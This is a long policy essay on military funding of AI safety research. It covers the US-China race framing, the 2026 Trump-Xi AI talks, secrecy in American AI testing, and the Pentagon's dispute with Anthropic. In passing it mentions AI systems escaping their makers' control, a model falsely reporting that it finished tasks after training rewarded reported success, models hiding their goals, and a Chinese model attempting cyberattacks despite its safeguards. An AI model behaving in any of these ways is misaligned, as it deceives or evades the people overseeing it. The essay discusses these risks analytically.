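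The case fits Sears's argument well, since both governments said they feared for humanity and neither would accept even a temporary disadvantage. But different language might not have changed anything. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and he had little reason to trust American inspectors. The rivalry may have caused both the nationalist framing and the failure of the negotiations.

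Efforts to control biological weapons went better, and Sears counted them as at least a partial success. President Nixon gave up the American offensive program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons altogether, opened for signature in 1972. Yet Nixon's decision rested heavily on national interest. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones, which were hard to control on a battlefield and cheap enough for poorer countries to copy. Ending the program served both national security and the safety of humanity, so Nixon did not have to choose between them.

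The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing it. A ban on dangerous AI that relied on promises alone would be open to the same kind of cheating.

Other scholars are stricter than Sears about how much governments have to do before a warning counts as a success. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that every attempt to get nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a threat to all humanity has failed so far. On the forum's reading, Sears considers the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly successful. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that national security and the security of humanity are often intertwined, since a nation can't survive the collapse of civilization. But he thinks relations among the great powers have to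 improve before nuclear disarmament can happen.

Critics can also cite the Manhattan Project as a reason for doubt. It began largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German program was nowhere near success. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project on moral grounds. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States was still at war with Japan, so its leaders had a reason to continue, but many of the scientists had joined to beat Germany to the bomb.

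Aschenbrenner's plan would be harder for officials to carry out, because they would have to recognize that they are well ahead and then use some of that lead to work on safety, after years of telling Congress that every month counts. A project's managers can always say that the rival may be closer than it looks, which would be hard to disprove in a secret race.

### The case that the framing adds little

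Someone who wants defense money can reply that the race began without them. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2025 the White House described AI as a race for "global dominance". Companies compete fiercely for customers regardless of what governments say. Given all this, a Pentagon grant for interpretability research is unlikely to alarm anyone in Beijing. AI Forge's projects would cost a tiny fraction of what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI.

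This argument is strong for small programs but weaker for a campaign that could tip a close decision about a huge one. If a president were undecided about a trillion-dollar government project, many respected safety researchers calling AI a national emergency might greatly influence the decision, but they would have little influence over the project's policy toward China afterward.

"Arms race" may also be the wrong name for the competition. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in 2021 that military AI did not meet the usual definition, which requires rivals to increase arms spending unusually fast. The proposed budget for 2027 makes his argument harder to defend. But he also warned that armies might rush untested systems into use for fear of falling behind, and they could do that without a rapid increase in spending.

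National security institutions have also produced a good deal of restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963, limited their long-range missiles and missile defenses in 1972, and agreed in 1987 to destroy a class of nuclear missiles. Defense and intelligence agencies supplied much of the expertise for checking that the other side complied. Richard Nixon signed the 1972 agreements and Ronald Reagan signed the 1987 one, and their long records as anti-communists made it hard to call them weak. Likewise, people who regard China as a threat may be the only ones who can persuade Congress to accept an AI agreement with it.

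But the Cold War agreements came late. By 1972 each side had well over a thousand long-range missiles, and the limits left both with enough to destroy the other. Luck helped the superpowers survive long enough to learn how to negotiate. If AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, governments may not have several decades to learn.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Two meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the fall of 2026 provide a recent test of whether treating AI as a national security contest rules out cooperation. The two governments reached some agreement, but officials' spoken claims went further than the written commitments.

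After Trump visited China in May, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Before the summit, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

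The result was narrower. The White House published the American text in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese text. Both texts establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

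Berkowitz also points out that it isn't clear what counts as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese lab that lost control of a model might wonder whether the channel covers the incident, and whether using it would reveal how advanced the lab's models are. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

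The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account presents these as separate remarks, not a joint commitment, and doesn't mention military decisions.

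The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling CNBC that both presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

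| Month | What the two sides reportedly agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Chinese Foreign Ministry statement |
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by or in November | Written statements from both governments |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| November | To keep AI under human control | Xi's own remarks, in the Chinese account |
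| November | To involve humans in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken claim |

Xi and President Biden had made a firmer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, including ones that armies make in seconds, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching the system on.

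The talks show that rival governments can discuss AI risks and set up a way to call each other, but not that the race has slowed. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship. The talks are also weak evidence that a defense framing helps, because Bessent and other economic officials did much of the preparation. The summer's reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control may have mattered more than anything the Pentagon did, since both governments could fear such escapes without trusting each other.

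### Would a safety program alarm China?

Jervis's question about telling defense from offense applies to AI research. Officials in Beijing can't see what American researchers intend, but they can see some of what the program buys and publishes. A university team that releases a method for detecting deception in models won't look like much of a threat to them, but a secret facility full of advanced chips will, even if everyone inside is working on alignment.

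Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety would look especially alarming to other countries, because its secret data centers and very powerful models would resemble those of a project to win the race. China would have to take Washington's word that the purpose was safety. If it prepared for the worst, as governments usually do, it might well build a facility of its own. CAISI+ would be much less alarming, since it needs only a few hundred chips and would test models that companies have already built.

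DARPA's agenda falls in between, because it mixes research that would help anyone who uses AI with work meant mainly for the American armed forces. A Chinese general would be right to worry about the military work, and calling both safety research could make China more suspicious of the harmless part.

Suppose that, in the race model, research halves how much precautions slow each team, so that each team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2. The leader can then adopt a safety level of 0.6/*e*, instead of 0.3/*e* in the earlier example. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70 percent to 40 percent. But if the campaign to fund the research raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance would be 40 percent both before and after, because the added enmity would cancel the benefit of the research.

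Sharing the results could help limit hostility, and it has a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea publicly in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. An unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so the United States lost little by sharing the idea.

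The details were more sensitive than the idea. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied when nuclear states help rivals with safety, found that complicated devices are harder to share because explaining them properly can reveal how the weapons work. Some AI safety knowledge is also more sensitive than the rest. The United States could share a test for deception that runs on a freely available model with China at little risk. Explaining how to apply the test to a secret American model would reveal a lot about that model. The race model suggests that knowing exactly how far a rival has got can itself be dangerous.

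Ben Bucknall and colleagues looked for safer areas of cooperation in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information, and judged that shared safety procedures and ways of verifying agreements were among the most suitable areas. Verification would be a particularly good use of defense money. Militaries have decades of experience with it, and a reliable way to check what a data center is doing would give both governments a reason to hold back even if they don't trust each other.

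## What does secrecy do to safety work?

The government classifies research when officials believe its release would damage national security. Only people who have a security clearance and need the research for their work may see it, and showing it to anyone else, whether a rival government or a colleague, can be a crime. These rules can keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, but they can also hide mistakes from the people best able to catch them. In 2026 the US government became much more secretive about its own AI testing and said little about why.

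### How classification can spoil research

Outsiders often find flaws in safety methods that the inventors missed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses against attacks on image classifiers, all from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partially. The inventors had tested their own defenses and reviewers had approved the papers, but the tests were too weak. If the defenses had been secret, an agency might have relied on them for years. A classified program can hire its own attackers, but there will be fewer of them, and they will work for the same agency as the inventors.

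Clearance rules also shrink the pool of researchers. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and the background check for the highest level often takes many months. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 only 37 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States. Some of the others have since become citizens, but a classified program would still exclude much of a field that is already short of people.

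Restrictions on models can have the same effect. In June 2026 the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the result as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Such a ban excludes foreign safety researchers as well as spies.

Even people with clearances may not see enough to find the cause of a safety problem. Secret programs divide their work into compartments so that one spy or careless employee can't give everything away. Suppose a researcher finds that a model falsely reports that it has finished its tasks. Another team may have caused this by rewarding the model for reporting success. If the training details are in a different compartment, the researcher may be unable to explain the false reports, and the training team may go on causing them.

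Secrecy lets the people who run a program decide whether anyone hears about its failures. Outsiders can't ask about a test they don't know happened, and Congress may learn of it only if officials choose to mention it.

### What compartments did in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss their work among themselves, because they could hardly have solved the design problems otherwise.

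The compartments hid a serious danger at Oak Ridge. The physicist Richard Feynman said in a lecture thirty years later that his colleague Emilio Segrè had visited the plant and seen workers moving tanks of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, the same way. Army officers there knew roughly how much of it a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium much more readily, so a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water. The radiation could have killed the people nearby, though the reaction would not have destroyed the city.

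Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the storage rooms. He insisted on explaining the physics to the plant's engineers, and once they understood it they could work out safe arrangements themselves. The plant became safer without anyone publishing anything, because people who already worked there learned something that others in the project knew. Similarly, staff at a secret AI data center would need to know if testers in another building had seen a model try to get past its restrictions.

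Secrecy was harder on scientists who objected to what the project was doing. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. The next month Leo Szilard, whose warnings had helped start the project, collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Groves held the petition until August 1, and Truman apparently never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army told him it was secret.

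Szilard's group could not take its argument against using the bomb to Congress or the newspapers, so its objection reached only the officials it was aimed at. An open debate might not have changed the decision, since Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists had advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

After the war, classification also protected officials from embarrassment. To learn how the body gets rid of plutonium, doctors working with the Manhattan Project had injected it into hospital patients, mostly without telling them what it was. In April 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The patients and their families could have used those documents in court, though most would have been of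 little use to a spy.

### What secrecy can protect

Nuclear history also offers a good argument for secrecy. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi agreed. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it wouldn't work. The German program relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the Germans, but the American paper would at least have shown Bothe his mistake.

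But withholding research can reveal information too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

Some AI safety findings are like Fermi's measurement. To learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers need questions whose answers would really help. If they published the questions with a model's best answers, they would give away part of a recipe. A report on how to get past a company's safeguards is useful to criminals until the company fixes them. Details of a training method could help a Chinese laboratory catch up. Testers also have a reason unrelated to security to keep their questions private, because a model that has seen them in training can pass without having the ability or good behavior the test is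 supposed to measure.

Most of these concerns call for leaving out particular details or delaying publication. Computer security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw, allow about 90 days for a fix, and then publish. The public learns that the flaw existed, and other researchers can check the repair. An agency that tests AI could publish how often a model completed an attack but leave out the instructions.

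### How American AI testing went quiet in 2026

Before June 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing center, published some of its findings about AI models. On May 5 the department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would let government scientists test new models for security flaws before the public could use them. The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website, ARY News reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, and officials did not explain why.

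On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also tells officials to design a voluntary framework with the AI companies within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users whom the developers and the government would choose together. The order does not describe this framework as classified.

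A week later, on June 9, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

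Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected within weeks. In a letter that his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish as much as possible. He pointed out that its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. Budd supported a role for the NSA but wanted the two agencies to work together.

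CAISI did publish some work on Chinese models that summer, including its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8. On July 23, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, four days before its developer's deadline for making it free to download. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes also disclosed that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

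That assessment could have helped criminals, since it identified a capable model with weak safeguards. The two governments evidently thought warning defenders was more important. The same reasoning would apply to many findings about American models, although those models were better at hacking, so publishing detailed results might be more dangerous. An American agency can also publish bad news about a Chinese company more easily than about an American company whose leaders visit the White House.

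The center also withheld some findings about Chinese models. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had called for such work. He asked why officials had blocked the center's assessments and requested an answer by September 1. The department does not appear to have published a reply. ABC News reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research.

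### The framework nobody outside could read

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not say what was in it. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Much of the AI industry did not know which models the rules covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune (2026). A small company can't easily prepare for a review if it doesn't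 know what would trigger one.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes concentrated executive power, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) gives the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group supports rigorous testing but says the administration was choosing which products companies could release, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress. The control it describes goes further than the order, which says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Still, a company whose models the government had just put under export controls might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

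Other groups urged publication in a September letter to the administration, arguing that more public discussion would help America keep its lead over China (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The government agreed that month to a narrower request. On October 30 it refused to release any of the records it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

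| What the government withheld | Pages | Date in 2026 | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

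The government's reasons are more convincing for some records than for others. It says it drew the names of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, and foreign hackers might also use the names to choose targets. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret. In the letter, officials warn of "grave damage to national security" and claim that they could not separate out anything fit to release. The framework may reveal how the classified hacking tests work, but a description of how a company applies for a review would normally be harmless.

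The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies only to information the government has properly classified. But the president's order had not classified the framework, and in August the White House official had talked about it as if it were unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may have contained classified passages all along. The government has not publicly explained this, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

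Officials have given even less explanation for the halt at CAISI. The fear of misuse comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. On the record, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between departments may also have played a part. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the center's findings could be changed or toned down to please the AI industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what they would have published.

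Britain's openness makes American secrecy less effective as a security measure. In July, Britain's AISI published hacking tests of Chinese models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their newest models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Hackers can read the British findings as easily as they could read American ones. Secrecy probably hurts the American public most, because it pays for CAISI's tests but learns more from AISI's.

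Keeping safety work out of the Pentagon does not guarantee that it will stay public. The 2026 episode involved a civilian center with a budget of only about $10 million, while DARPA, a military agency, was publishing its safety research agenda.

### The research the Pentagon leaves open

American policy on secrecy in research goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and in 1982 they pressed scientists to withdraw about a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found that year that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage. It concluded that the country would be safer if its scientists worked quickly and openly than if they tried to keep their findings secret.

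President Reagan largely accepted this in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work, and should consider doing so before awarding the money. The directive is meant to stop officials from funding open research and then asking for vague limits on publication when they see the results. In November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that the policy still applied.

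Pentagon guidance from 2010 ties the policy to budget categories. Work funded as basic research (6.1) counts as fundamental, as does applied research (6.2) that universities do on campus, with rare exceptions. Prototypes (6.3) don't get the same presumption. A professor with a 6.1 grant to study why models deceive users can therefore expect to publish and to hire foreign students, but a contractor who turns the findings into a monitor for military AI agents may not be able to do either.

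The directive has several gaps. A president can revoke it without asking Congress. It makes an exception for restrictions required by law, which can include export controls. It also leaves out proprietary research, which matters more for AI than it did for the university science of 1985. A company that lends researchers an unreleased model may insist on reading their paper first, and may object to publication even if the Pentagon does not. The directive would not have helped CAISI much, because it protects research that the government funds, while CAISI's reports are the government's own assessments.

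AI Forge, DARPA's university program, is mostly open, since DARPA prefers teams to release their results under open-source licenses. That preference would be tested if a team found something that others wanted kept quiet, such as a simple way to make a leading company's model hide its goals. The company would want time to fix the problem, the NSA might want to know whether the method worked on Chinese models, and other researchers would need the details to check it.

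## Who decides what counts as safe when the military pays?

Anyone who pays for safety research has to decide what "safe" means before judging the results. Military agencies usually call a system safe if it works reliably and does what its operator intends. A system can meet that standard and still harm a great many people. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over the difference, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's models.

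### How a funder shapes a field

A funder shapes research by choosing the problems, the tests and the teams that get a second grant. Researchers adjust to those choices, so the funder rarely needs to tell them what to conclude. A professor who wins a grant will steer doctoral students toward the sponsor's problems, and some of those students will later teach the subject as they learned it.

Military money can produce excellent science and still lead researchers to neglect parts of a field. After the Second World War, the US Navy paid for much of American oceanography because it needed to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. The historian Naomi Oreskes argued in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that scientists learned a great deal about how sound travels through water but paid little attention to the ocean as a habitat. But the Navy also paid for Alvin, the small submarine from which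 scientists found animals living around hot springs on the seafloor in 1977.

For AI, the clearest statement of what the security agencies want is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It tells them to give priority to research on four properties:

- **Reliability:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
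- **Robustness:** it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones its designers did not intend.
- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".
- **Controllability:** people can monitor what it does and correct it.

A good deal of alignment, interpretability and control research would qualify under the memorandum's definitions, though the memorandum provides no money for it. The definitions leave open who chooses a system's objectives and how the system affects everyone else. Other passages forbid unlawful surveillance and require respect for constitutional rights, so the limits on a military system come from the law and from commanders. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which set the goals for the systems they buy, also had 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI, and some of those methods may be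 classified.

### When obedience does harm

Suppose an intelligence agency asks an AI system to identify everyone who attended a protest. The agency buys phone-location records from a data broker, as American agencies have done without warrants. The system matches the phones to home addresses, finds the owners' names and lists the people each owner met that week. It makes no mistakes and leaks nothing, and the agency's lawyers have approved the project.

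This system is perfectly aligned if the standard is operator intent. DARPA's AI Forge agenda uses that standard, and by it the system has nothing to fix. But the people on the list are worse off, and some of them will stay home next time. A developer who thinks safety means not harming people in general would want the system to refuse.

A system that decides for itself which orders to follow has dangers too. It might refuse an order that would have saved lives, and voters can't remove it. Soldiers would have good reason to distrust a missile defense that might not fire when ordered. So a military system needs to follow instructions, and someone other than the operator needs to limit what those instructions can be. That could be a legislature, a court or the company that built the system.

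### How engineers decide what is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think the field of AI safety makes a more basic mistake by equating alignment with safety. In traditional safety engineering, they point out, a system is safe if it is unlikely to harm people, the environment or important property. An aligned system, one that does exactly what its designers intended, can still fail that test.

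Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. In Starr's approach, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and someone has to act when a risk exceeds that threshold. Engineers then estimate the risk and try to bring it below the threshold. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life.

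Starr also thought adding up harm was not enough. Many people consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the total is the same. He believed democracies take such feelings into account, while autocracies and military organizations care more about the welfare of the whole. He saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts decide which risks are acceptable instead of just measuring them.

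Engineers often express thresholds as safety integrity levels. These apply to protective equipment, such as a valve that has to close when pressure gets too high:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 |

Once someone has set the threshold, the builder writes a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Under the American military's own standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and minimize the rest.

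### How talk of a race lowers the bar

No public body has set such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have set their own instead, and have changed the meaning of engineering terms in doing so. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas a traditional safety case shows that a system meets an existing one. Companies also promise that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or say how unlikely such an event has to be.

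Talk of an arms race makes low standards look prudent. If the worst outcome is losing to China, testing a system for a year seems more dangerous than deploying it untested. Khlaaf and West also blame low standards on talk of existential risk, which they think makes safety easier to dismiss and draws attention away from failures engineers can measure and toward powers AI might have one day. In a 2025 speech, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants, though the reliability of power plants depends largely on safety engineering.

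Their American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use. They write that it looked at general capabilities when it should have tested whether a given system was safe for a given mission. Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, was designed for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer had warned against using commercial models in operations.

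The deadliest examples come from Israel's war in Gaza. According to press investigations, the Israeli military used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb, Lavender to pick out suspected militants, and Where's Daddy to detect when a suspect had gone home. It also used commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models handled Arabic poorly. One algorithm used cell-phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, so it missed people whose phones were off and children who had none. Khlaaf and West say these tools contributed to the large number of civilian deaths. The Israeli military has said its analysts check targets themselves.

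Errors in such a chain add up. If the translation, the choice of target and the civilian count are each right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right about 86 percent of the time.

Khlaaf and West are right that a safety promise without a number is hard to check, and that a high score on general tests doesn't show that a model can choose targets. Their case against warnings of existential risk is weaker. Their military examples show officials in a hurry, but none shows an official accepting a riskier system because someone warned about extinction. They cite an article by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt as an example of treating AI development as a race, yet Hendrycks opposes a national crash project to build superintelligence. Many people who warn of extinction also want AI companies to slow down.

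The threshold method is also hard to apply to loss of control. In 1975 American engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown at a type of reactor that had never had one by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a language model, so an estimate of how likely it is to deceive its operators would be mostly guesswork. Khlaaf and West could answer that nobody should use a system whose risks can't be estimated. That position is consistent, but it would rule out nearly all current models for serious military work.

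### Are military standards stricter?

Supporters of defense funding can reply that the armed forces often demand more reliability than ordinary customers do. Since 1968 the United States has required that a warhead's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion under normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime, while no company promises comparable reliability for a chatbot.

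Khlaaf and West would agree that the old standards are strict, but they complain that the Pentagon isn't applying them to AI. The evidence since they wrote is mixed. NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing and a national test range, but it also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to supply the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the office that oversees weapons testing to cut its staff by about half.

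Strict standards also protect some people better than others. A reliability test can show that a missile hits the building its crew selected, but not that the building was the right one. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft over Iraq for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Pentagon investigated such mistakes closely because they killed its own side. A military has less reason to look hard for errors that kill foreign civilians, who have no representative in Congress.

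The reply is therefore a good reason to fund military research on reliability, but not to let the military define safety for everyone.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

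Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), following the court's account, reports that in January 2026 Hegseth, now called the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

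Hegseth responded on February 27 by publicly ordering his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and made the formal decision on March 3. The government normally uses this label for suppliers that might expose its systems to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon had contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

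The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9:

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily sided with Anthropic |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | The judges refused to suspend the label |
| August | California | Lin found the label under one law illegal |
| September 25 | Washington | A panel upheld the label under the other law, 2 to 1 |
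| October 13 | Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Lin found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on the use of AI. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the Washington majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to keep it from doing authorized work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defense work.

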